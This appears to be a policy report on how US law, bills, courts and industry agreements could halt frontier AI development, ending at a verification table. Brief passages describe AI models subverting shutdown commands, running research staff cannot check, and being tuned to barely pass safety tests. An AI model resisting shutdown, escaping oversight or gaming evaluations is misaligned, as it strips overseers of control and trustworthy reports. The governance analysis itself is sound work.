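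There are so few frontier AI companies that a rule covering all of them might look more like *Londoner*. But later rulings put more weight on the kind of facts involved than on the number of companies. In *United States v. Florida East Coast Railway* (1973), the Court let a regulator set charges for freight cars without an oral hearing because the charges applied to railroads generally and singled none out. An official who halts all automated AI research because of what the technology can do would therefore probably owe no company its own hearing, but one who halts five companies because of how each trained its models probably would.

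In an emergency, a regulator can order a halt before holding a hearing. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors stop dangerous mining at once, since the operator could contest the decision soon afterwards.

A general rule avoids individual hearings, but the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets a slower procedure for it. The agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments, responds to the important ones and explains its final decision. It normally has to wait another 30 days before the rule takes effect. Companies can then ask a court to strike the rule down as arbitrary or capricious, and the court reviews the evidence and reasons the agency had at the time. All this often takes more than a year. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that four years after Congress passed a law on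 reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, "reportable incident" still has no settled definition.

An agency can skip public comment and the waiting period for good cause, which exists when they would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". Courts read this exception narrowly. On January 13, 2022, the Supreme Court accepted it for a COVID-19 vaccine mandate for health-care workers, because a delay would have left patients less protected over the winter. The exception waives only procedure, so an agency still needs authority from Congress for the rule itself. On the same day, the Court blocked a vaccinate-or-test rule for about 84 million workers, because the workplace-safety law behind it probably didn't give the agency such a broad power.

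### Could the government send every developer its own order?

The July text of the FRONTIER Act, in the U.S. House of Representatives, doesn't provide for a general halt, but the Secretary of Commerce could issue five orders on the same day. Hearing officers could hold the hearings in parallel, and all the lawsuits would go to one court in Washington.

Final orders lapse after 90 days, so keeping five developers halted for a year would take a final order and three renewals for each. That would require 20 written findings, each based on the facts about that developer at the time. If the Commerce Department has published methods for judging the danger, it must also apply them to each developer before making a finding. It can skip this step if it has published none, which gives it a perverse incentive not to publish.

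One advantage of parallel orders over a rule is that a single successful plaintiff is less likely to end the whole halt. A court that finds a rule unlawful will often set it aside for everyone. If the Secretary has instead issued five orders and one developer wins in court, the other four remain in force unless they share the same flaw.

The bill's exclusivity clause would also make section 8 the only federal means of acting on imminent catastrophic risk, so a sector-wide rule based on such a risk would be unenforceable, however good its evidence. The clause wouldn't prevent a rule against a more distant danger, but that rule would need its own legal basis, and the bill grants very little rulemaking authority. The Office of Rep. Trahan describes that authority as "narrow". Officials could make rules about developers' safety frameworks, the licensing of evaluators, and what counts as a substantial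 change to a model. They could raise the computing threshold that defines a frontier model but not lower it, so a developer that found a way to train equally dangerous models with less computing power would fall outside the law.

The rules on safety frameworks might offer a partial way around this. Every large developer would have to publish and follow a framework covering, among other things, how it decides whether to use a model in-house. Officials would set the minimum contents, and could try to require every framework to include a promise to stop internal use of a model that crosses a specified threshold. This would be a conditional sector-wide halt, binding every large developer in advance but stopping only those that reached the threshold. Developers would object, and might well win, on the grounds that a power to set the contents of a document doesn't include a power to stop research,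 and that the exclusivity clause forbids such a requirement anyway.

All this concerns the July text, and Congress could remove the exclusivity clause or exempt general rules from it.

### Refusing every licence

Under a licensing law, work needs government approval, so officials can halt the whole sector by withholding all approvals. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues report that the bill would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model and would rely on independent organisations to do the testing. They say it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach.

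Other senators have proposed similar controls. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would require developers above a computing threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that a separate Senate draft would combine a power to block unsafe models with a duty of care for AI companies.

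The effect of a delay depends on whether the law treats a missed deadline as approval or refusal. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises a proposed framework that would let developers release a model if the government's evaluators missed their deadline. Such a system restrains developers only if the evaluators can keep up. Officials couldn't use it to halt the sector by withholding decisions, but they could if the law treated a missed deadline as refusal.

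Courts have allowed some freezes on licences and struck down others. In 1979 a federal appeals court let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stop considering applications to recycle plutonium while the government studied whether the technology would help spread nuclear weapons. In 2024 a federal judge in Louisiana blocked a pause on new approvals for exporting natural gas, and in 2025 a federal judge in Massachusetts struck down a freeze on permits for wind power. Both judges thought the government hadn't given adequate reasons. An AI regulator that froze all approvals would need to explain what it was studying, why it couldn't judge models individually in the meantime, and when it expected to finish.

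Even a lawful freeze would stop only releases, so developers could go on training new models and using them for research.

### Limits on how fast capabilities grow

The SAFE AI Act is the main proposal that directly addresses AI-accelerated research. According to Hashim and colleagues, the discussion draft would let CAISI require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs to" frontier development. CAISI could also require specified levels of "meaningful human oversight". Hashim thinks this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before internal use as well as before release.

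A limit on inputs would be easier to enforce than one on capabilities. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration varied so much with the method of analysis that a company accused of exceeding a limit could pick the figure that suited it. Officials can count computing power, at least if they can inspect the data centres. A rule that people must choose and approve each experiment would be harder to check than a computing limit, but it would address the research loop most directly.

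It is less clear whether the draft would permit a complete halt. A limit on the rate of growth could be zero, but a developer would argue that Congress meant only to slow development and would have said so plainly if it had meant to stop it. The power over inputs raises the same question. If the sponsors want the regulator to be able to stop the whole sector for a time, saying so in the bill could prevent years of litigation.

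The other problem is that most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, CAISI could not impose its first limits until July 2028, several months after the date by which Jurkovic forecasts superintelligence will arrive if nobody slows down. The emergency power would start sooner, but the sponsors mean it for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, so it looks closer to section 8 than to a power over the sector. Congress could start the limits on automated research early without changing the rest of the timetable.

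### A moratorium passed by Congress

Congress can avoid most of these difficulties by ordering the halt itself. Under *Bi-Metallic*, Congress needn't give each company a hearing, and the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't apply to Congress. The law would have to define the companies by what they do, because the Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish particular people or companies without a trial.

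Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, the Artificial Superintelligence Ban Act, would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying AI that surpasses human intelligence, could overthrow a government, or has dangerous abilities such as subverting commands to shut down (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has set up rules and a process for reviewing models.

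The pause is the more practical part of the bill. A ban on systems that "surpass human intelligence" would leave developers and judges to argue about which abilities count, since models already surpass most people at some tasks and not at others. The pause doesn't depend on that definition, but its length depends on how quickly the government can build an agency. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened a year after Congress created it in 2010, and an AI regulator would also have to write its rules, so the pause could easily last 18 months or more. The bill's opponents would have a strong incentive to delay the agency's supporters, but its supporters might be just as happy if the agency opened late.

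Congress shows little sign of passing such a law. Stanciuc reports that senators of both parties told the Associated Press in September that they expected no AI legislation to advance. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which may improve the chances of regulation. A ban would still need the President's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

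A frightening enough incident could change this quickly. In 2022 President Biden asked Congress on a Monday to prevent a national rail strike, and he signed the bill that Friday. But Congress was imposing a labour agreement that negotiators had already written. A law halting AI could pass as quickly only if someone had drafted it beforehand.

A state could also act. None of the three leading federal bills would override stronger state laws, although the Senate draft that Stan described in September would. California could restrict research at the many AI companies based there, but a company could move the work to data centres and offices elsewhere.

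### What the President could do alone

The President has no general power to stop an industry in an emergency. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he could not do so without authority from Congress or the Constitution.

Congress has since passed laws for particular kinds of emergency. The broadest is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the President block transactions after declaring an emergency. The threat must come largely from outside the United States, and a foreign country or national must have an interest in the property involved. A research loop inside a Californian company does not easily meet either condition, even if the company has foreign investors. The law also protects the exchange of information, and federal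 judges relied on that protection in 2020 to block President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok.

The Supreme Court narrowed the law further in February 2026, when it held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that a power to "regulate" imports didn't let the President impose tariffs. A ban on transactions is closer than a tariff to what the law describes. But given that ruling, a court is unlikely to read a law about foreign property as allowing a halt on domestic research.

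The Defense Production Act lets the President allocate materials and facilities for national defence and require companies to put defence orders first. He could perhaps use it to direct computing power towards military or safety work, leaving less for capabilities research. An order meant only to keep computers idle would be much harder to justify.

Export controls are the most usable existing power. Congress has exempted them from the usual rulemaking procedure, so the Commerce Department could send every leading developer the kind of letter it sent Anthropic in June 2026. Because AI companies employ many foreign researchers, these letters would slow research across the sector, but American employees could keep working and the models could keep running.

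### How developers would fight a halt in court

Developers who had done nothing wrong would complain that the government had evidence about one company and stopped five. This objection defeated the first drilling moratorium in 2010. The government's best reply is a record that explains why the danger is probably shared, and a quick release from the halt for any developer whose model passes the test. The objection has much less force against an Act of Congress, because judges uphold most economic laws if lawmakers could have had a rational reason for them, and don't require a record.

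Companies would also argue that a halt violates their freedom of speech, since a model's code and answers are partly expressive. Courts have accepted that code can be speech while letting the government regulate what the code does. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that would ban TikTok, an app with about 170 million American users, unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court assumed that the law affected speech but found that it served an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, which was keeping Americans' data from a foreign adversary. The government could similarly defend a halt on training or automated research as a limit on a dangerous activity. Its case would be weaker if the order also stopped people from publishing papers or weights, so a careful order would exempt papers and deal with weights separately.

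A halt could cost a developer billions of dollars, and the Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes. The case law favours the government. In 1942 the government closed the country's nonessential gold mines so that the miners would move to more important wartime work. The owners sued, and in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) the Supreme Court held that the government owed them nothing, because it had not taken over the mines or used them. The Court also ruled in 2002 that a 32-month moratorium on building around Lake Tahoe wasn't automatically a taking. A permanent ban that made a company's models worthless would be riskier for the government. Even then, the usual remedy is compensation, so the developer might win money without ending the halt.

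The objection most likely to succeed is that Congress never clearly gave the agency this power. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear authorisation before an agency makes a decision of vast economic and political significance. In August 2021 the Supreme Court ended a national moratorium on evictions during the pandemic because the public-health law behind it didn't clearly allow one. That law mentioned measures such as fumigation and pest extermination. An agency that based a sector-wide AI halt on a general duty to promote safety would probably lose for the same reason. To meet the objection, Congress would have to pass a law stating that the agency may stop frontier development at every covered company, and for how long.

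A company might then argue that Congress had handed over too much of its power, but this argument rarely works. In June 2025 the Supreme Court rejected it in a case about charges on telephone companies, because the law gave the regulator enough guidance. An AI law could provide similar guidance by naming the dangers that justify a halt and limiting how long a halt can last.

### A dangerous finding on a Monday

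Suppose the regulator learns that developer A's newest model is running most of the company's research by itself, and that staff can no longer check the changes it makes to its successor. Four other developers are two to four months behind and use similar methods, but the regulator doesn't know how they use their models in-house. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act might have prevented this gap. The bill would have CAISI track how AI systems research and develop their successors, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

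Under the law as of December 2026, the regulator could ask the other four to stop their research but couldn't order them to. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company have signed a White House accord on safety controls, but it is self-regulation (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The signatories have agreed to hire outside auditors, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The Commerce Department could send export-control letters by Tuesday, with the drawbacks already described.

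The bills would give the regulator different options. The timings below are estimates that assume Congress has passed the relevant law and officials are ready to use it.

| Power | When it could bind the other four | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Export-control letters (in force) | Tuesday | Use by foreign nationals |
| FRONTIER orders, July text (bill) | Tuesday on a preliminary judgement, or about three weeks later with test results | Training, release and internal use |
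| MONITOR licensing (bill) | Within days | New releases |
| SAFE limits (discussion draft) | No sooner than 18 months after enactment, then days or months | Automated research |
| A new Act of Congress | Friday at the very earliest | Whatever Congress chose |

Under the FRONTIER Act, a cautious Secretary would demand extra assessments from the other four developers on Tuesday. If the evaluators took two weeks and each developer then had a few days to respond, orders could follow in the third week, binding only the developers whose own models had caused concern.

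A bolder Secretary could issue provisional orders to all four developers on Tuesday, arguing that similar methods probably produce similar dangers. Courts could hear only constitutional challenges at that stage, so the orders might stay in force for up to 45 days even if the evidence was weak. In practice, this would briefly halt the whole sector, though Congress did not design the power for that purpose. The Secretary could make the orders easier to defend by stopping only unsupervised research with each company's newest models, testing all four during the 45 days, and lifting the order for any developer that passed.

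Research automation by itself hardly fits the bill's definition of an imminent catastrophic risk, which is an obstacle for both versions. If the Secretary couldn't make that finding even for developer A, the exclusivity clause would make matters worse by preventing the Commerce Department from openly using its export controls for the same purpose.

The SAFE limits fit this danger best. Once they were in force, CAISI could require human approval of research decisions at all five companies. Ordinary rulemaking would take many months, but the process might take days if CAISI had good cause to postpone public comment. Developer A's short lead would help show good cause.

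Congress could allow a faster halt by writing a temporary standstill into any of these bills. A formal finding of dangerous research automation at one developer would automatically require all developers above a set size to suspend the same activity for, say, 30 days. Evaluators would test each company in that time, and any company that passed could resume early. Because a general law would impose the standstill, the regulator would not need evidence about the other four on the Monday, only by the end of the 30 days if it wanted to keep any of them halted.

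## Can developers halt together by agreement?

As of December 2026, the main US federal proposals for halting AI work are still bills and drafts. Developers could in principle stop together without waiting for Congress. Five chief executives could agree on terms in a week, and those terms could cover any work they chose, including internal use. A joint pause might replace a sector-wide order or serve until the government can issue one. The main legal obstacle is antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to agree to produce less.

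### How a coordinated pause would work

The most detailed plan dates from 2023, when two researchers at GovAI, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme with five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check every frontier model for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it. The developer also stops work on similar models, restricts access to any that customers already use, and publishes no related research.
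3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The first developer contains the model, works out why it failed and tries to make it safer. The others take matching measures where they need to.
5. Work resumes once a safety threshold is reached.

The pause starts only when a model fails its tests, whereas the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter asked all labs to stop training runs for six months. Felstead (2026) recalls in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the letter attracted tens of thousands of signatures but no lab paused.

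Alaga and Schuett don't say how dangerous a model must be to fail its tests. They want pauses to be rare because stopping is disruptive, but they also don't want to miss a dangerous model. They suggest that resuming might require harder and more varied tests than the ones the model failed. This seems wise, since a developer could otherwise train its model to barely pass the original tests.

The paper describes four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who has authority over the pause.

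| Version | How other developers find out | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Published test results | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | The developer tells them | The other developers, with contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | The auditor tells them | The auditor | The auditor |
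| Required pausing | The regulator tells them | The regulator | The regulator |

Voluntary pausing had a partial trial in the summer of 2026. In response to news of the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic checked its own records and suspended its hacking tests, though no developer had to do either.

Under a pausing agreement, developers would sign a contract and an independent arbitrator would settle disputes. A developer could still break the contract and pay the penalty, since courts are often reluctant to force a company to do what it promised. Alaga and Schuett suggest making penalties large enough, and tying them closely enough to revenue, to deter this. They also suggest that the Frontier Model Forum could require developers to promise to pause as a condition of membership.

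They see more promise in a mutual auditor, which would run the same tests on every participant's models. Critics doubt that the industry would settle on a single auditor, because auditing is profitable and rival firms would enter the market. Developers could then choose a lenient auditor. The paper allows for several auditors but concedes that they would struggle to agree on a danger threshold.

The voluntary White House accord described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) is a move towards using several auditors. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The audits could supply the test results that a joint pause needs, but hiring an auditor doesn't commit a company to stop when a rival's model fails.

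Required pausing would make the same steps a legal duty. Alaga and Schuett think developers should eventually have this duty, partly because this is the only version in which a democratic government takes part in the decision. Required pausing would work much like a standing shared-feature halt.

### Which models are similar enough?

The scope of a coordinated pause depends on which models count as "similar". Alaga and Schuett mention architecture, size, training data and computing power as possible criteria, but leave the choice of criteria and cutoffs to later research. They also don't define "related" research.

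The criteria can give very different answers. Suppose developer A's model fails a test of whether it can help someone design a pathogen, and three other developers have models in progress:

- B used as much computing power as A but removed research on dangerous pathogens from its training data.
- C used a tenth as much computing power but trained its model on the outputs of A's.
- D is using the same amount of computing power and the same kind of data as A, but is only halfway through training.

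A rule based on computing power would stop B and D but miss C, which may have copied the dangerous ability. A rule based on training data would stop D but not B. A rule based on architecture would probably stop all three, because nearly all leading language models are variants of one design, the transformer. Under that rule, almost any failed test would halt the whole sector.

The definition of similarity has to involve some prediction, because the scheme is also meant to keep a dangerous capability from emerging in models that don't yet have it. An alternative is to run A's test on the other models and stop those that fail. This works well for finished models, but D's model might pass today and fail next month.

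One workable rule would be to presume that a model is similar to A's if it used at least half as much computing power, or if its developer trained it on the outputs of A's. Developers would pause each such model until it passed the test. Models still in training would have to pass again at regular intervals. B would lose perhaps a few weeks, C would have to stop despite its small size, and D could continue as long as its model kept passing.

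That rule suits misuse, where the danger lies in what a model can do. For loss of control, how a developer trained its model matters more, because a bad tendency may show up only once in thousands of runs and tests can miss it. The pause should then cover developers that used the same training environments or methods, even if their models pass the tests. For AI-accelerated research, the pause should depend on how developers use their models. Any developer whose models choose and run its experiments should stop using them that way, whatever the models' design.

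Alaga and Schuett want developers to stop publishing "related" research, so that nobody can use it to reproduce the dangerous model, but are less sure that developers should stop doing it. They also warn that companies might keep improving their algorithms during a pause and make a sudden leap when it ends. To prevent this, they propose designing the pause so that it actually slows capabilities research, which seems to imply that research on capabilities has to stop too. Otherwise, most of the research loop could continue during a pause, as it probably did during Anthropic's six-week training delay.

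Nobody with a stake in the outcome should decide which models are similar. Once A has to stop, it will want the pause to cover as many rivals as possible, while B and D will argue that their models are different. The paper notes that a leading developer might dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its competitors, and that a lagging one might do so to catch up. It proposes transparent tests and protection for whistleblowers, which would help expose a faked test result but would not settle an honest disagreement about similarity.

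An auditor is better placed to decide, because it could compare confidential training records without showing them to competitors. But a company might lose billions of dollars on the auditor's judgement, and could sue the auditor if it disagreed. The contract should therefore set the criteria before any model fails and limit the auditor's liability. When the criteria don't fit the case, a regulator has more legitimacy than a private firm to extend the pause.

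### How well does the plan answer its critics?

An internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release led the attack on Hugging Face. The attack makes one objection to halting development look much weaker. Some critics had agreed that a developer shouldn't release a dangerous model but saw no reason to stop developing it, because a model that nobody outside could use seemed harmless.

The paper's reply to worries about China has held up less well. Alaga and Schuett argued that US pauses would be too short for Chinese companies to catch up meaningfully, that export controls limited those companies' access to chips, and that fear of the Communist Party discouraged them from building frontier models. By 2026, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI were publishing models only months behind the best American ones, so the last argument has failed. The first still holds for a pause of a few weeks, but not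 for a year-long one.

Another difficulty is that safety research can improve capabilities. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that makes models better behaved and more useful. The paper suggests limiting the data and computing power available for safety work during a pause, and capping how much more capable a model may become. These limits could slow the search for a fix, so whoever supervises the pause would have to adjust them to the problem.

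Alaga and Schuett acknowledge that they had no empirical evidence for the benefits of their scheme. They also admit that they are not experts in antitrust, which is the plan's biggest problem.

### Why the law distrusts a joint halt

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Read literally, this would forbid almost any business contract, so courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. A violation also requires an agreement between separate parties, so a company that stops making something on its own initiative doesn't violate section 1, whatever its reasons.

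Agreements to limit output are among the most suspect because they have much the same effect as fixing prices. Suppose five bakeries each sell 1,000 loaves a day at $3. If they all agree to bake only 800, without discussing price, bread becomes scarcer and the price might rise to $4. Each bakery then takes in $3,200 instead of $3,000 and spends less on flour, while customers pay more for less bread.

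Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But a few kinds of agreement are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without considering justifications. Agreements to limit output usually fall into this category. A joint pause is formally an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products, so Felstead thinks a court might also treat it as illegal per se.

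In one exception, *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court weighed the benefits of limits on televised college football because teams can't play in a league without agreeing on some rules, but it still struck the limits down. AI developers would struggle to use this exception, since each can sell a chatbot without its rivals' cooperation.

Even if a court weighed the benefits of a pause, it might refuse to count safety among them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended an ethics rule against members bidding against each other on price, arguing that price competition would lead to cheap, inferior engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition is good for the public, so companies couldn't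 defend an agreement by arguing that competition in their industry is dangerous.

Felstead sees some merit in the argument that frontier AI is different because its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who aren't party to any transaction. But a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired an engineer, and that didn't persuade the Court. AI's risks do differ in scale, and a judge might stretch the law to allow a short pause after an alarming test, but a company's lawyers can hardly rely on that in advance.

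Losing an antitrust case would be expensive, because successful private plaintiffs receive three times their losses. If a pause reduced the value of a subscription by $1 a month for 20 million people over six months, their losses would be $120 million and the damages would be $360 million. A court could make any one of the companies pay the whole sum. State attorneys general can sue as well, even if the federal government has decided not to.

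### Why a credible pause looks like a conspiracy

A developer will stop only if it trusts its rivals to stop too. That requires a clear commitment, a duty to report failed tests, some way to check compliance, and a penalty for cheating. Felstead points out that these same features would prove in court that an agreement existed and what its terms were. Price-fixing cartels need much the same arrangements, because each member is tempted to cheat.

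The legal risk therefore varies between the four versions. Voluntary pausing is fairly safe legally because each developer decides alone, but it gives none of them much assurance. A formal agreement gives the most assurance of the three private versions and carries the most legal risk. Felstead considers separate contracts between each developer and a mutual auditor more defensible, but one company's failed test would still reduce another's output.

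Alaga and Schuett hope that contracts with a third party would avoid the antitrust problem. Courts have sometimes found a conspiracy even where each company had its own contract with a third party. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld a finding that Apple had organised a price-fixing conspiracy among book publishers, although Apple had a separate contract with each. An auditor acting as the third party has no comparable interest in the outcome, which should help the developers' case. But if each developer signs only because it knows the others are signing, a court could infer that they have agreed with one another.

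The paper also advises developers to make their commitments independently, to share news of dangers without mentioning plans to pause, and not to retaliate against companies that keep going. Following this advice would lower the legal risk, but it would also remove most of the reasons developers have to trust one another. Even an independent commitment can come close to being an agreement. Anthropic has offered to pause if its rivals verifiably do the same, which isn't an agreement on its own but could become one if a rival accepts.

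### The subscribers' lawsuit

The first major legal test of whether AI developers can agree to slow down began before any formal pause existed. On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and that this would make subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

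Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. On September 12, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each responded publicly that day, and the plaintiffs treat the exchange as an agreement. Huamani (2026) adds in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs trace the alleged agreement to the open letter that employees of several labs signed in July.

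This looks like fairly weak evidence. Executives can agree that an industry should slow down without promising one another that they will. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar behaviour by competitors isn't enough to show a conspiracy. The public exchange set no date, no limit on training and no penalty. If the companies had negotiated a pause that could work, the plaintiffs would have a much stronger case.

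The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They could hardly object to the lobbying, because the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying from antitrust claims since 1961, even for laws that would limit competition. Developers can therefore safely campaign together for a mandatory halt, even though they can't make an agreement to halt voluntarily.

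### Does safety cooperation need a waiver?

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the essay at the centre of the lawsuit, proposes three steps towards slower development. Anthropic would take the first step alone, by admitting outside evaluators. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei concedes that some of this coordination is "legally challenging" and would need government support. The third step is global coordination. He distinguishes these steps from halting training or technical progress.

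Fortune reports that he asked the government to mediate talks between companies or to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not "need to wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" before starting work.

They may both be right, because they could have different activities in mind. Companies can probably share the details of a security flaw or a method for testing models without a waiver, since neither limits what anyone produces. Evan Miller, a lawyer, argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). A limit on how fast competitors may improve their products is much harder to defend. Even with the waiver for conversations that Amodei asked for, companies could discuss a pause but might still break the law by agreeing to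 one.

Officials reacted coolly. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an antitrust exemption while also seeking new regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thought the regulations would shield established companies from new competitors, though he stressed that this was his personal opinion. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that by October the administration was calling the companies' request for a broad exemption "moat-digging".

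Some people outside government were also suspicious. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse and proposed their own way to structure safety talks. The suspicion is reasonable, because a pause that froze the current ranking would suit whoever was ahead. But companies can want an exemption for selfish reasons and still be right about the danger, so it makes sense to judge a proposed pause by its terms. A pause would do little to protect a monopoly if an outside auditor triggered it, it ended on a fixed date, and newcomers could resume on the same test as everyone else.

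Congress has considered narrower antitrust relief. Senators sought to put a limited antitrust exemption for AI companies into the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Just Security describes another proposed bill, meant to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate collaboration on AI security risks.

### What could federal guidance do?

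The Justice Department and the FTC are revising their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Several respondents to their public inquiry asked for protection for joint safety work. Felstead suggests new guidelines could describe when to judge a pause under the rule of reason instead of condemning it automatically.

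The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of unnamed antitrust experts about agreements to slow AI and published their answers in November in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance. Some recommended business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a specific plan. One expert warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another argued that developers' incentives make regulation in advance the best policy.

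One expert wanted guidance but doubted that agencies could weigh safety against lost competition at all, because the Supreme Court's decision in *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids it and guidelines can't overrule the Court. Neither guidelines nor a review letter would stop subscribers or states from suing. Official guidance would therefore encourage companies to share safety information, but probably wouldn't give them enough confidence to halt together.

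The Defense Production Act offers firmer protection. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and gives companies that follow such an agreement a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. The Act might cover joint work on securing model weights, but it suits a joint halt less well because Congress mainly wanted to help companies prepare for emergencies and produce more.

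### Why a legal duty solves most of the problem

If Congress required developers to stop when a model crossed a specified threshold, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, as Felstead argues. Each company would be obeying the law, not keeping a promise to its rivals. The Supreme Court used similar reasoning in *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), holding that a city's rent limits didn't violate the Sherman Act, because the city had imposed them. If the landlords had agreed on the same rents among themselves, they would have been fixing prices.

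Companies would still have to be careful not to go beyond an order. If the law required a 30-day halt and the developers privately agreed to add another 30 days, they would have no protection for the second month. They would face a similar risk if they agreed among themselves which models counted as "similar", so the regulator should decide that, even if the developers know more about the technology.

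An exemption could still be useful as an interim measure. Congress might find it easier to let companies pause together than to force them, and it could limit the permission to pauses that follow a failed independent test, last no more than 60 days and have public terms. But any developer could refuse to join, and the company with the weakest safeguards might have the most to gain by refusing. An order would bind developers in the United States whether or not they agreed to it.

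An agreement could include foreign developers, such as one in Beijing, that Congress can't order to stop. But such a pause would also need protection under foreign competition laws, since the European Union's main treaty also prohibits agreements that restrict competition. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that the EU's antitrust chief said in September 2026 that competition between AI companies reduces risk, so EU regulators might resist a joint halt as much as US regulators.

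## How could a sector-wide halt be verified, at home and abroad?

A halted developer could keep using its model in secret, and under a sector-wide halt every developer would be tempted to do so. Inspectors therefore need evidence that would convince a suspicious competitor, and perhaps a suspicious foreign government.

### What an inspector would have to see

A large training run is the easiest AI work to notice. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. Nvidia's H100, a GPU commonly used as a unit of computing power, performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at half its top speed. At that speed, 20,000 H100s would take nearly four months to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which the FRONTIER Act's rules would begin if Congress passed the bill. They would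 use as much electricity as a small town.

Smaller experiments are harder to spot. Researchers usually try a new training method on a small scale before using it in a large run. A test on 1,000 chips for one day takes about 4 × 10²² operations, less than a two-thousandth of 10²⁶, and it looks much like other work in a data centre. These tests matter because a better method lets the next large run achieve more with the same chips.

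A model that does research is even harder to detect, because running a finished model (inference) takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett notes that a model trained on tens of thousands of GPUs can run on a cluster of only a few.

### What each measure would catch

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, list 35 measures that could support a coordinated halt. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff have proposed an international ban on developing superintelligence. They rate a measure's readiness as high if it faces no technological hurdles, medium if it needs significant effort, and low if it has no working prototype. The table gives their ratings for nine of the measures, along with this report's judgement of what each would catch and miss, based on how it works.

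| Measure | Readiness | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track chip shipments | High | New chips going to undeclared sites | Chips sold before tracking began |
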